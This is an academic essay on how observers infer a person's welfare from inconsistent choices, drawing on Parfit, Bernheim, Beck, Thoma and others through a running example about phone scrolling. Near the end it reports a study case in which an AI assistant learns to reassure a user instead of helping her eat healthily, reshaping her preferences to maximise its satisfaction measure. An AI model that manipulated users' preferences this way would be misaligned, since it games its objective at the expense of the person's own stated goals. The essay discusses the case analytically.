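W(s) = V(e(s))

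The designer can pick any function V, such as total pleasure or average calm. Whichever he picks, two histories that give the chooser the same experiences give her the same welfare.

Suppose the woman writes a great novel in one history and only has the experience of writing it, on Nozick's machine, in another. Since e(s) is the same in both, no V can rank her life on the machine lower. Anyone who thinks she loses something by plugging in must reject every V that depends only on e(s), including those that have nothing to do with pleasure. Surveys of how people react to the machine may help show whether she loses something, but a system that uses V could not take the answer into account.

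Undiscovered deception is a more realistic case that raises the same issue. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he strongly wants others not to deceive him, but they do and he never finds out. He compares two preference-based theories. Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about features of one's life that one can detect by introspection, so it implies that the deception does him no harm. The Success Theory counts all preferences about one's own life, so it implies that the deception is bad for him. An objective-list theorist can agree that it is bad for him, but say that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, rather than the other way around.

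Suppose that the woman's dinners with her friends score 8 for enjoyment, and that they would score 8 even if her friends laughed at her as soon as she left. A designer could write her welfare as

W = enjoyment + kL

where L is 1 if her friends are really fond of her and 0 if they are not. If k is 0, both dinners are worth 8 to her, as a hedonist would say. If k is 3, the dinner with real friends is worth 11 and the other is still worth 8. A designer who defines welfare on states of the world can leave k open. By defining it on experiences alone, he sets k to 0 for good.

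If the woman chooses a dull but loyal friend over a charming one whose disloyalty she could never discover, her choice looks like evidence that k is above 0. The designer with the experience function has to explain it another way. He could say that she wanted the feeling of security, that she made a mistake, or that she wasn't choosing for her own good. He might be right, but he has to give some explanation of this kind however often she makes this choice and whatever reasons she gives.

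Some rivals to hedonism remain possible, including Preference-Hedonism, which isn't just a theory about pleasant feelings. Parfit borrows from Griffin the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On Preference-Hedonism, thinking in torment was the better state of mind for him. A list of goods that contains only states of mind also remains possible. But the formula is stricter than the experience requirement as stated in words. A veridical hedonist accepts the requirement but cannot use V, because e(s) leaves out whether the things he enjoys are real.

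The main argument for the requirement is that welfare can otherwise depend on almost anything. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, reports T.M. Scanlon's remark that nobody could have even a provisional duty to improve a person's welfare by changing the colour of Uranus in the year 20,000. Griffin saw the appeal of the requirement but feared that it would also exclude accomplishments and authentic relationships. Hersch replies that it excludes only those that make no difference to experience. Under the requirement, a researcher gains nothing if her work leads to a cure she never hears of, which seems reasonable to Hersch.

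It won't seem reasonable to someone who thinks that achievement is good in itself, since the researcher has achieved what she set out to do. The Uranus example shows that welfare needs some boundary, but a rule that counted only facts about the person's own life would also exclude Uranus, and it would include the cure. A designer who adopts the experience requirement therefore needs a further reason to limit welfare to what people feel.

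If welfare is defined on states of the world, a designer can still adopt hedonism by writing W(s) = V(e(s)), provided his description of the world includes experiences. A log of clicks and purchases contains neither the woman's enjoyment nor her friends' loyalty. If welfare has to be a function of the log, hedonism and most of its rivals are excluded, except as guesses about what the clicks indicate.

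### Choosing for someone else

In a 1977 essay, Sen distinguished two kinds of concern that could keep the woman on her phone late at night, replying to her unhappy friend. If she acts from sympathy, her friend's misery makes her own life worse, so she benefits when the friend cheers up. If she acts from commitment, she replies even though she expects to be worse off than if she had done something else. For example, she may think she owes her friend an answer even though she would be happier asleep.

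A self-interest filter should keep the choices a person makes out of sympathy and set aside those she makes out of commitment, but the two look identical from outside. The distinction also depends on an idea of welfare, because commitment means choosing what one expects to be worse for oneself. A woman who stays up all night to help a friend will call it a sacrifice if she thinks of her welfare as how she feels. If she thinks that being a good friend is part of a good life, she may deny that she has sacrificed anything, even though she is just as tired.

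Could a designer do without a filter? Mark Overvold's *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), the usual starting point for this debate, argues against theories that identify a person's self-interest with what she most wants to do, all things considered. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) retells its central example. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and have happy lives.

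The theory implies that the father didn't sacrifice himself and that nobody ever could, though it seems obvious that he did. An act is self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed, and worse for the person than something else he could have done. If the father acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants to do. If he is also fully informed, the theory implies that what he most wants is best for him, so no alternative could have been better for him. Sen had already accused economists of "definitional egoism" for a similar reason.

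Heathwood thinks the argument defeats only the kind of desire theory that ranks whole lives by which one the person prefers. He favours adding up the satisfied and frustrated desires that each life would contain. Suppose the father's wish for his sons has a strength of 100, and that if he lived, the decades ahead would bring him satisfactions worth 300 after subtracting his other frustrations. His life so far is the same either way, so it can be left out. Dying then gives him 100, while living gives him 300 minus 100 for the frustrated wish, or 200. The father prefers to die, but the longer life would be better for him, so his death is a sacrifice after all.

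If his wish has a strength of 200, the totals are 200 for dying and 100 for living, so the theory implies that his death was best for him. Heathwood accepts that his theory may seem to allow too little self-sacrifice, but he argues that such cases look much less like sacrifices when we describe them properly.

Heathwood's reply rescues the desire theory but is little help to a designer who can observe only choices. His theory needs no self-interest filter, since every desire counts. But the designer must then estimate the desires the father would have had over decades he never lived, and the father's choice doesn't reveal them. If the designer instead treats every informed choice as best for the chooser, he adopts the kind of theory that Overvold attacked. Leaving out the filter is therefore a substantive assumption that hedonists and objective-list theorists would reject.

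### Where to draw the line

The usual test for a filter is Parfit's case of the stranger on the train, whose recovery you hope for but never hear about. Almost everyone wants to say that his recovery doesn't benefit you. The experience requirement implies this, but so do several other rules.

Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. He admits that it may be unclear what this excludes. An exile who can't contact his children might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that this isn't really a desire about the exile's own life, so if an avalanche kills one of the children and the exile never knows, his life has not gone worse. But suppose the exile worked hard to give his children a good start, and their lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. His desire to be a successful parent was about his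 own life, so this is bad for him even if he never knows.

Overvold's more formal rule counts only desires for things that could happen at a given time only if the person existed then. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, objects that this still counts a desire to do one's duty, even when doing it requires great personal sacrifice. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, challenges both rules with the example of a sports fan. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want things for themselves, and that desire is as much a part of who they are. When the team wins, something seems to have gone well in the fan's life, though the desire was about the team. He says the problem still has no generally accepted solution.

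Barrett proposes counting only what a person wants for her own sake. He treats desire as a relation between the person who has it, what she wants, how strongly she wants it, and for whose sake she wants it. A father can want his daughter to win the same award, equally strongly, for her sake or for his own. If you want the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, his recovery doesn't benefit you. But parents often want their children to flourish partly for the parents' own sake, which explains why parents are better off when their children do well.

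| What counts towards her welfare | A stranger recovers and she never hears of it | Her team wins and she is delighted | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything she wants | Counts | Counts | Unrestricted desire theory |
| Only what she experiences | Does not count | The delight counts | Hedonism and other theories of mental states |
| Only desires about her own life (Parfit) | Does not count | The win does not count | Success Theory |
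| Only desires for things that require her to exist at the time (Overvold) | Does not count | The win does not count | A restricted desire theory |
| Only what she wants for her own sake (Barrett) | Does not count if she wanted it for the stranger's sake | The win counts if she wanted it for her own sake | A desire theory that asks whom each desire is for |
| Only what brings her a good on a list | Does not count | Counts if the list includes pleasure | Objective-list theory |

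All but the first of these rules pass the test of the stranger, so the test does little to show which rule is right. The rules differ on people close to the chooser and projects that matter to her, which take up much more of most people's lives than strangers on trains do.

Filtering out choices by motive can also exclude something that an objective-list theorist considers good for the chooser. If friendship is good for people, and being a good friend means doing some things for the friend's sake, the woman's late-night replies are part of something good for her. Barrett's rule excludes them because of her motive. An objective-list theorist would include them, even if the woman had never thought of them as doing herself any good.

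### Asking the chooser

Asking people which choices they made for their own sake may seem to spare the designer from drawing the line himself. Suppose the woman says that on 65 of her 80 evenings with the phone she was there for her friend. If the observer discards those evenings, 15 evenings of scrolling and 20 of reading remain. If she follows her welfare apart from random slips, as in the simplest version of the earlier model, the estimated advantage of scrolling, ΔW, falls from 1.386 to ln(15/20) = −0.288, so reading now looks better for her.

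But suppose the observer asks whether she was there at least partly for her own sake. She says yes for 40 of the 65 evenings, because she likes being the person her friend turns to. He keeps those 40, which leaves 55 evenings of scrolling against 20 of reading, and ΔW becomes 1.012. Scrolling looks better for her again, though she has answered honestly both times. Barrett describes a spectrum of such mixed motives, with the example of a joint project that you might want to succeed for your own sake, your partner's, or both in any proportion. An observer has to choose a cut-off or a system of weights, and he can't tell from the woman's answers which to use. Either way, he also assumes that the evenings he keeps show what she would have done on the others if her friend had been well.

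"For your own sake" may not mean "good for you" either. Barrett has to distinguish the two, because otherwise his theory would define welfare in terms of itself. He imagines a parent who tells a grown-up child, in effect, that they are very well off but living wickedly, and that the parent wants them to be good for their own sake, even if it makes them worse off. The parent isn't confused, since people can want something for someone's sake because it would make that person's life more virtuous or meaningful, without thinking it would raise the person's welfare.

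A woman could take the same attitude to herself. She might study philosophy for her own sake, find it miserable, and say that it has made her life more meaningful but no better for her. On Barrett's theory, it has made her life better for her, because she wanted it for her own sake and got it. A hedonist would agree with her that she is no better off. An objective-list theorist would count the knowledge as a benefit whatever she says. They can all accept her account of her motives and still disagree about whether her studies should pass the filter.

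The observer could ask more directly which choices she thought would be good for her. Her answers would depend on her own idea of welfare. If she is a hedonist, she will leave out the evenings that were important but unpleasant, whereas if she thinks friendship is good for her in itself, she will include some of them. Asking her at least keeps the designer's theory out of the filter. In easy cases such as the stranger on the train, most people would probably give an answer that most theorists could accept.

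In harder cases the designer has to decide how far to trust her. Hausman's evidential view of preference requires that people's choices aim at their own good, and Hersch argues that nobody can reliably pick out such choices without a theory of wellbeing. Hersch also argues that treating people's values about their own welfare as always correct is already a subjectivist position, since an objectivist thinks people can be wrong about what is good for them. If the designer allows that the woman may be wrong about which evenings were good for her, he needs some standard other than her answers to tell when she is.

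## Does deciding which choices are mistakes require a view of what is good for people?

Many behavioural economists hope to find that standard in the woman's own preferences. They suppose that she has consistent true preferences beneath her inconsistent choices, and that an observer can recover them by removing the effects of error. They call this preference purification. If it works, the judgment that she scrolls too much rests on her own preferences and not on the observer's opinion of phones.

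Purification is meant to handle cases where people choose differently in circumstances that seem not to matter. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, cites a study in which workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar, to be delivered at noon a week later. Their choices depended on whether they made them early or late in the afternoon, even though the snacks and the delivery time were the same. An economist who wants to give the workers what they truly prefer has to decide whether the early or the late choices reflect their true preferences.

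Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) designed a method for people who make decisions for others, such as doctors. The doctor asks the patient about hypothetical choices and fits her answers to prospect theory, a model in which people give losses extra weight and distort probabilities. He then removes those two features and treats what remains as her real preferences.

Suppose an operation has an even chance of adding four good years to a patient's life or taking two away. If she gives losses 2.5 times the weight of gains, the operation is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 2 = −0.5 to her, and she refuses it. A doctor who treats the extra weight as a mistake leaves it out, gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and concludes that she really prefers to have the operation. But perhaps she would mind losing two years she was counting on far more than she would value two extra ones. In that case the extra weight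 is part of what she cares about, and the doctor has overruled her. Her answers would be the same whether the extra weight was a mistake or part of what she cares about.

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) asked what people would have to be like for purification to make sense. In Beck's summary of their answer, each person would need an inner rational agent, a psychological mechanism that produces consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts them. Purification would remove the distortions to recover those preferences. Infante and colleagues object that no plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent.

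Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains how Sugden later developed the objection. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at eye level. Sugden thinks this is because the display draws their attention to some features of the food at the expense of others. On his account, the same process leads a customer to take a banana one day and chocolate the next, and psychologists can explain both choices without assuming a second mechanism that would have chosen correctly if the display had not affected her. Even a customer who reasoned perfectly might go by the display, because her wishes for a cheap, healthy and tasty snack may not be precise enough to settle how much taste she should give up for health.

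Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone would prefer if she were rational, without supposing that there is a second agent inside her. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets them immediately afterwards. He thinks it is uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational.

Beck agrees with Hausman but thinks he needs to explain what purified preferences are. Beck's own account is based on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how she came to have them. One of its requirements is that if you intend to stay healthy, believe that this means choosing fruit, and believe that the choice is up to you, then you intend to choose fruit. Your purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of you who meets all such requirements and is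 otherwise as much like you as possible. The account doesn't require this imaginary person to be part of your actual psychology.

Beck acknowledges that there may be several ways to make a person consistent. The woman with the cake could give up the cake or stop caring about her health. Beck suggests that the second change might clash with many of her other attitudes. If two changes would leave a person equally close to how they actually are, he breaks the tie with what he calls a platitude about welfare, such as that health is generally good for people. Otherwise he gives platitudes little weight. If a woman whose attitudes were all consistent preferred cake, he would take her preference as better evidence than the platitude.

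On this account, a view of what is good for people is needed only to break ties, and it can be one that almost everyone shares. But the woman with the phone may be a harder case. Suppose she means to finish her novel, believes that she will manage it only if she leaves the phone alone, and picks up the phone anyway. She would be equally consistent if she put the phone down or gave up on the novel. To break this tie, Beck would need a claim about reading that almost everyone accepts, and a hedonist is unlikely to accept one if the novel bores the woman.

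### Mistakes about means

Thoma argues that true preferences must be either states people are actually in or preferences they would have in better circumstances. If they are actual states, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are hypothetical, they may reveal little about what a person wants now. Someone who already had all the publicly available information might have no desire left to read, but this doesn't show that she has no interest in reading now, when she lacks that information.

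Thoma's solution is to start from the desires that underlie people's preferences, which concern features of their options such as taste, cost and healthiness. These desires set a person's ends. A preference for one snack over another is a judgement about means, which people often make on the spot and can get wrong by their own standards. Thoma imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. An observer can call this a mistake without any view about whether sweet things are good for people.

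An observer who does this uses the chooser's ends as his standard. He holds a desire theory of wellbeing only if he adds that her welfare consists in getting what she wants. Thoma doesn't add this. She uses "welfare" for whatever economists should consult when they weigh a policy's effects on individuals, and she points out that economists might defer to people out of respect for their autonomy, even if people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. Someone who defers for that reason needs no theory of wellbeing, but he can't present his results as estimates of how well people's lives are going.

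The appeal to respect for autonomy may also support more deference than its proponents intend. Thoma asks why, if we should defer to people who are mistaken about what is ultimately good for them, we should not also defer to people who are mistaken about the means to their ends.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, presents a rule he developed with Antonio Rangel that doesn't require anyone to find true preferences. They describe a decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is the frame, meaning any feature of the situation that might affect what the person picks but that the observer does not count when judging the result, such as the order of the snacks. C(X, d) is what she chooses from X in frame d. The observer discards decisions that he has reason to distrust, and G is the collection he keeps. One option ranks above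 another, written x P* y, on this condition:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

Option x ranks above option y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she has sometimes chosen each when both were available, the observer ranks neither above the other.

Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but takes a when all three are available. Under P*, a ranks above b, and b above c. Options a and c are unranked because she chose c when only those two were available, but a when b was also available. Bernheim and Rangel proved that P* never forms a cycle, provided the observer knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options. They also proved that any more decisive ranking would overrule at least one of her choices. An observer who ranked a above c would be judging her wrong to choose c over a, though he had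 found no fault with that decision.

The woman scrolled on 80 evenings and read on 20 when both the phone and the novel were available, so the rule gives no ranking. Watching her for longer won't produce one, because a single exception is enough to prevent it, but excluding some of the evenings will. Suppose the phone was charging beside the sofa on the 80 evenings when she scrolled, and in the kitchen on the 20 when she read.

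| Evenings the observer keeps | Her choices | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80 scrolling, 20 reading | None |
| Only those with the phone in the kitchen | 20 reading | Reading above scrolling |
| Only those with the phone by the sofa | 80 scrolling | Scrolling above reading |

Excluding choices can add rankings but never remove them, because each exclusion leaves fewer possible exceptions. Here, dropping either the sofa evenings or the kitchen evenings produces a complete ranking, but the two rankings are opposite. The observer might drop the sofa evenings because the lit screen captured her attention, or the kitchen evenings because she forgot about the phone when she couldn't see it. He needs a reason to believe one explanation over the other, and he can't get it from her choices.

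### Grounds for exclusion

Bernheim wants observers to exclude a choice only if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences. In his example, a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that the man is blind, we should go by his choice of x. We can say this without knowing what x and y are, let alone which is better for him.

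Addiction is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for learning which cues predict rewards. They conclude that an addict's choices in the presence of those cues rest on badly processed information, and that observers should rely on choices the addict makes elsewhere. Accepting this means regarding the craving as a faulty forecast about the drug and not simply as a desire for it. A simple desire theorist has to count the daily dose in Parfit's drug example as a benefit, and has no reason to set the craving aside unless satisfying it frustrates other desires.

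Bernheim doubts that economists can go much further than this, because different accounts of error often fit the same choices. He illustrates this with a standard model of impatience. In a simple version, a person gives full weight to enjoyment today and half weight to enjoyment on any later day. She will take 10 units of enjoyment today over 15 tomorrow, since 10 is more than 7.5. But she will wait for 15 the day after tomorrow instead of taking 10 tomorrow, since 7.5 is more than 5. One of these choices looks like a mistake, but it is unclear which.

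| | Today | Tomorrow | The day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that fit her choices | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True weights if the present tempts her too much | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True weights if she worries too much about the distant future | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If she gives too much weight to the present, she was wrong to take the 10 today. But if she gives too much weight to the distant future, she was right to take it, and her mistake was waiting for the 15. By her true weights, that 15 was worth 3.75 and the earlier 10 was worth 5. Economists usually give the first explanation, but the second fits her choices equally well.

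Brain scans might show that different regions respond to immediate and delayed rewards, but Bernheim argues that they can't show which response is the preference and which is the interference. He makes the same point about models in which a person first rules out certain kinds of option and then picks her favourite from the rest. Economists call the second step her preference, but they could just as well call the first step that.

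Observers who use a criterion that doesn't mention error still have to make judgements of their own. If they follow what the person usually does, they have to decide what to count. Counting evenings favours scrolling by 80 to 20, but counting places to charge the phone gives a tie, because she scrolls in one and reads in the other. They could instead keep only choices that are consistent with each other, but any single choice is consistent with itself, so they would have to decide how large a consistent group has to be.

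Bernheim can accept many gaps in the ranking because he defines welfare as choice, not as wellbeing. He offers several defences of this definition. Choice may be the best available guide to wellbeing, societies that respect choice may serve their members better, or people may simply have a right to decide for themselves. Only the last is independent of wellbeing. Checking whether either of the others holds requires some idea of what wellbeing is.

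### Values behind rival theories of error

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists should state the values they use to connect inconsistent choices with welfare. They separate an economist's theory of welfare from her theory of error, which attributes mistakes to context.

They define context by sorting each option's features according to whether they influence the person's choice, whether she knows about them, and whether they are relevant to how good the option is for her. A contextual feature influences her choice but isn't relevant. Their example is a voter considering a politician called Smith, who has a centrist programme and a team that artificially boosts his visibility on social media. The programme influences the voter and is relevant. Smith's visibility also influences the voter, though he doesn't know it, and the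 economist regards it as irrelevant. She also thinks the manipulation should count against Smith, but the voter might learn about it and regard it as fair campaigning. The economist decides which features are relevant, and her theory of error depends on that decision.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev identify three values that economists use:

- Normative individualism: x can be better than y for a person only if she would choose x over y in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in all of them.
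- Normative context-independence: what is better for her does not change with the context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

If context never affected anyone's choices, the first value would imply the other two, and economists could hold all three without noticing that they can conflict. But if someone chooses x over y in one context and y over x in another, consumer sovereignty implies that her welfare ranking reverses, which context-independence rules out. The economist then has to give up one of the values or make no welfare judgment about the case.

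In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Subjects were told that one programme would save 200 for certain and another had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same programmes in terms of deaths, only 22% chose it. Most people would agree that the wording is irrelevant, but that doesn't settle which wording distorted people's choices, or how cautious they ought to be. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev apply their scheme to five approaches, which resolve such conflicts in different ways.

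| Approach | Where the welfare ranking comes from | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Choices that don't conflict, after exclusions | Misunderstanding the options |
| Behavioural paternalism | What the person would choose without cognitive biases | A choice due to bias or an irrelevant context |
| Quantitative intentional stance | Preferences estimated from simple laboratory choices | Departures from those preferences |
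| Opportunity | No ranking of options; the aim is to give people more of them | Nothing |
| Experienced utility | Pleasure and pain added up from moment to moment | Presumably, any choice that lowers the total |

The approach in the last row defines error in hedonist terms, so it doesn't avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing. Sugden, who proposed the opportunity approach, avoids the choice by refusing to judge which options are better for people. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that he then has nothing to say about addicts who wish they could stop. The other three approaches start from choices, but behavioural paternalists also require choices to be consistent across contexts, and in studies of saving they often assume that people would like to be more patient. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suspect that this preference is the economists' own.

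They advise looking for the right theory of error before the right theory of welfare. They would keep normative individualism but replace consumer sovereignty with consumer autonomy, under which an observer may defer to a choice only if the person knows about every irrelevant feature that influences it and accepts that influence. Knowledge alone isn't enough, because someone can know exactly why she picks up the phone and still wish she didn't. An observer who follows this advice would tell the woman that she scrolls whenever the phone is beside the sofa, and then see whether she accepts that influence.

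This is a modest and attractive policy, but it is not neutral between theories of wellbeing. Under normative individualism, reading can't be better for someone who would never choose it in any context. An objective-list theorist thinks it could be, and so does a hedonist if the person would have loved reading once she tried it. One could reply that she would surely choose to read in some context, perhaps after years with a good teacher. But if contexts like that count, normative individualism excludes hardly anything. In the terms used earlier, it is a narrowing assumption, and how much it narrows depends on how far a context may differ from her present circumstances.

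### Three estimates of the same bias

Suppose three observers apply the earlier formula to the woman's hundred evenings. They all set β to 1 and can express welfare on the same scale. The log-odds of scrolling are 1.386, so each observer finds the bias b by subtracting their own estimate of ΔW, the welfare advantage of scrolling, from 1.386. The figures are invented.

| Source of the estimate | ΔW | b | Evenings in 100 she would scroll without the bias |
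|---|---|---|---|
| Her mood ratings, lower after scrolling | −0.5 | 1.886 | 38 |
| Her calm choices in the morning, 60 to 40 for scrolling | 0.405 | 0.981 | 60 |
| A list of goods that includes reading | −1.5 | 2.886 | 18 |

All three observers agree that something besides welfare draws her to the phone. The observer who uses her morning choices attributes 20 of her 80 evenings of scrolling to it, but still thinks scrolling is better for her. The observer with the list attributes 62 evenings to it. Their estimates differ not in how accurately they measure the same bias but because each observer has decided what is good for her, or at least what indicates it, and called the remainder bias.

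The first two observers also need error models for their own evidence. Bernheim points out that people may use the middle of a rating scale for whatever is normal for them. If the woman rates each evening of scrolling against her usual evening of scrolling, and does the same for reading, her average ratings will be about equal even if she enjoys one much more. The observer who trusts her morning choices assumes that nothing biases her in the morning. But she may like to think of herself as a reader when she makes those choices, and then her 40 choices of reading would overstate its appeal to her.

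Some errors would be obvious to all three. If the woman pours herself vinegar, believing it is tonic water, they can all discard the choice, as they could with the salt in her coffee. They may also agree that she made an error about time when she picks up her phone expecting to spend five minutes on it and spends an hour. But to know whether that error matters, they have to ask whether she would have done something else had she known, and whether that would have been better for her.

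People with different views of wellbeing can disagree about whether a choice was a mistake even when it rests on a false belief about a plain fact. Suppose a woman spends an evening with a charming friend, and would have stayed at home if she had known he was disloyal. Bernheim's standard seems to give a reason to exclude her choice, at least if she had the evidence and failed to put it together. Yet if she never finds out, a hedonist can accept that she was wrong about her friend and deny that she made a mistake about her welfare. Everyone chooses without knowing countless facts, and an observer needs to know her ends or have a theory of what is good for her to decide which of those facts matter.

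### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a machine could learn people's biases instead of relying on someone's guess about them. They simulated people with various biases moving about small grid worlds, and trained a neural network to reproduce how each simulated person planned. Because behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases, they had to assume that a person plans in the same way across many tasks. They also had to assume either that the machine knew the person's true goals in some of the tasks, or that her behaviour was close to optimal.

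Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the researchers lost more accuracy than they gained, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. Their work is now several years old and machines are far better at such approximations, but greater computing power doesn't remove the need for the added assumptions. To know the woman's true goals in some tasks, the machine would need a set of evenings for which somebody already knew whether scrolling or reading was better for her. If it instead assumes that she is close to optimal, it starts by assuming that b is small, and 80 evenings of scrolling will then look like good evidence that scrolling is better for her.

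Skalse and Abate (2024) found that in inverse reinforcement learning, a very mild error in the behavioural model can often lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The woman's case is simpler, since any error in b produces an equal and opposite error in ΔW. But a small error can still reverse the advice. The observer who trusts her morning choices puts b at 0.981. If b is really 1.5, ΔW is −0.114 and she would be slightly better off reading.

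People may also still be learning, a case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026) take up. Suppose the woman scrolled on 45 of the first 50 evenings and on 35 of the last 50. The total is still 80, but the log-odds of scrolling fell from 2.197 to 0.847. If she was discovering how much she enjoys novels, the later evenings are the better guide to her welfare, and even they may understate how good reading is for her. But the first novel may have been dull and the second gripping, or her friends may have stopped posting. In that case her options changed, and her earlier choices were not mistakes. An observer who treats the early evenings as errors assumes that there was a fixed fact about her welfare and she was getting closer to it.

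### The principle of charity

The philosopher David Lewis posed a more general version of this problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and desires if we knew every physical fact about him. One of his answers was a principle of charity. We should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing. In a later paper, Lewis noted that without some such principle we could attribute absurd desires to anyone. If a man looks after himself, he might want a long life, but his behaviour also fits a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

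Bernheim makes the same point from economics. He expects most readers to rule out the idea that a person systematically picks what she likes least. He asks on what basis they do so and how far they will go in ruling out similar ideas, since neither question can be answered from her choices.

Suppose an observer thinks, on grounds of charity, that the woman is 99 times more likely to tend to do what is better for her than to tend to do what is worse. By Bayes's theorem, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one predicts it better than the other, and both of these can be made to fit her evenings equally well. The odds are therefore still 99 to 1 after a thousand evenings, and observing her never tests them.

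If we take Lewis's "ought" at face value, nobody can interpret behaviour without a view about which desires are reasonable. But an observer could rely on a weaker principle, that Karl probably wants the sorts of things that people with his background usually want. This is a claim about how people are, and it is enough to dismiss the man who cares about Mondays. It will go wrong with unusual people. A charitable observer of Rawls's grass-counter would probably conclude, mistakenly, that he counts blades of grass to calm his nerves.

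Neither principle amounts to a theory of wellbeing, because a desire can be reasonable even if satisfying it isn't good for the person who has it. The father who died to send his sons to college had a desire any parent can understand. Charity also can't settle the disagreement about the hundred evenings. Wanting to be in a good mood, to chat to friends and to have read more novels are all ordinary desires. A charitable observer could attribute all three to the woman and still not know whether b is 0.981, 1.886 or 2.886.

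## Whose preferences count when a person's preferences change?

A charitable observer still assumes that the woman with the phone has one set of desires to discover. But suppose she asks an AI assistant to help her read more, and its advice changes what she wants.

If the assistant encourages her to read over the next hundred evenings, she reads every evening and goes on wanting to be a reader. If it reassures her that there is nothing wrong with scrolling, she scrolls every evening, and after ten guilty evenings she no longer wants to read. Before the change, she would score an evening's reading at 6 and an evening's scrolling at 2. Afterwards, she would score them at 3 and 8. These figures are invented, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and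 to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

| Preferences that count | Total if the assistant encourages her | Total if it reassures her | Better course |
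|---|---|---|---|
| Those she held at the start | 600 | 200 | Encourage |
| Those she holds on each evening | 600 | 740 | Reassure |
| Those she holds at the end | 600 | 800 | Reassure |
| Both sets, weighted equally | 450 | 500 | Reassure |
| Both sets, with two-thirds of the weight on the earlier | 500 | 400 | Encourage |

The last two rows follow the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people facing such changes should take a weighted average of what their different selves value. The advice switches when the earlier preferences get five-ninths of the weight, and we can't tell from her choices what the weight should be.

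Adding scores across the change also assumes that an 8 means the same before and after it. If she has merely started scoring more generously, and we cut her later scores by a quarter to correct for this, the total for reassurance in the second row falls from 740 to 560, below the total for encouragement.

### How much each theory needs a rule

A hedonist doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later preferences. He asks how pleasant each evening was, and if scrolling without guilt really is more pleasant than reading, the assistant did her good. Even if he defines pleasure as an experience that a person wants to continue, only what she wants during the experience matters. But he needs a rule for combining pleasures over time. The simplest is to add them up, but some philosophers think that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total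 pleasure.

A change in standards can still mislead him about how much pleasure there was. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that institutions shape the aspirations people judge their lives against. A woman who has come to expect less of her evenings may rate them more highly without enjoying them any more.

An objective-list theorist can judge the change itself. If appreciating literature is good for people, the woman lost something when she lost her taste for novels, however content she is now. But a hybrid theorist who thinks the listed goods benefit only people who want them has to say when they must want them.

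A desire theorist has to make this choice, and each row of the table corresponds to a different desire theory. One counts a desire only if the person still has it when what she desired happens. Others also count desires she has given up. Some philosophers even hold that satisfying a past desire makes the past go better. On this view, if she finishes the novel at sixty, when she no longer cares about it, she benefits her thirty-year-old self, who did care.

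The choice matters most when someone can change her desires at will. *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) discusses Faith, who can become an astronaut or take a pill that is guaranteed to change what she prefers. If welfare comes from satisfying preferences, it seems as sensible for her to start wanting what she has as to get what she wants, which most people find absurd. Appealing to idealised desires doesn't help, because the pill could change those too. The paper argues that the things Faith prefers give her reasons to pursue them, and that taking the pill doesn't respond to those reasons. On this view, it is imprudent for her not to become an astronaut, though taking the pill isn't imprudent in itself.

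### A rule about value or about evidence

Picking a row of the table doesn't require thinking that preferences matter in themselves. An observer who treats them only as evidence of the woman's welfare also has to decide which to consult. He might trust her later preferences because by then she has tried both kinds of evening, or her earlier ones because the assistant had not yet influenced them. Someone else might follow her original request simply because she made it, without claiming that this is best for her.

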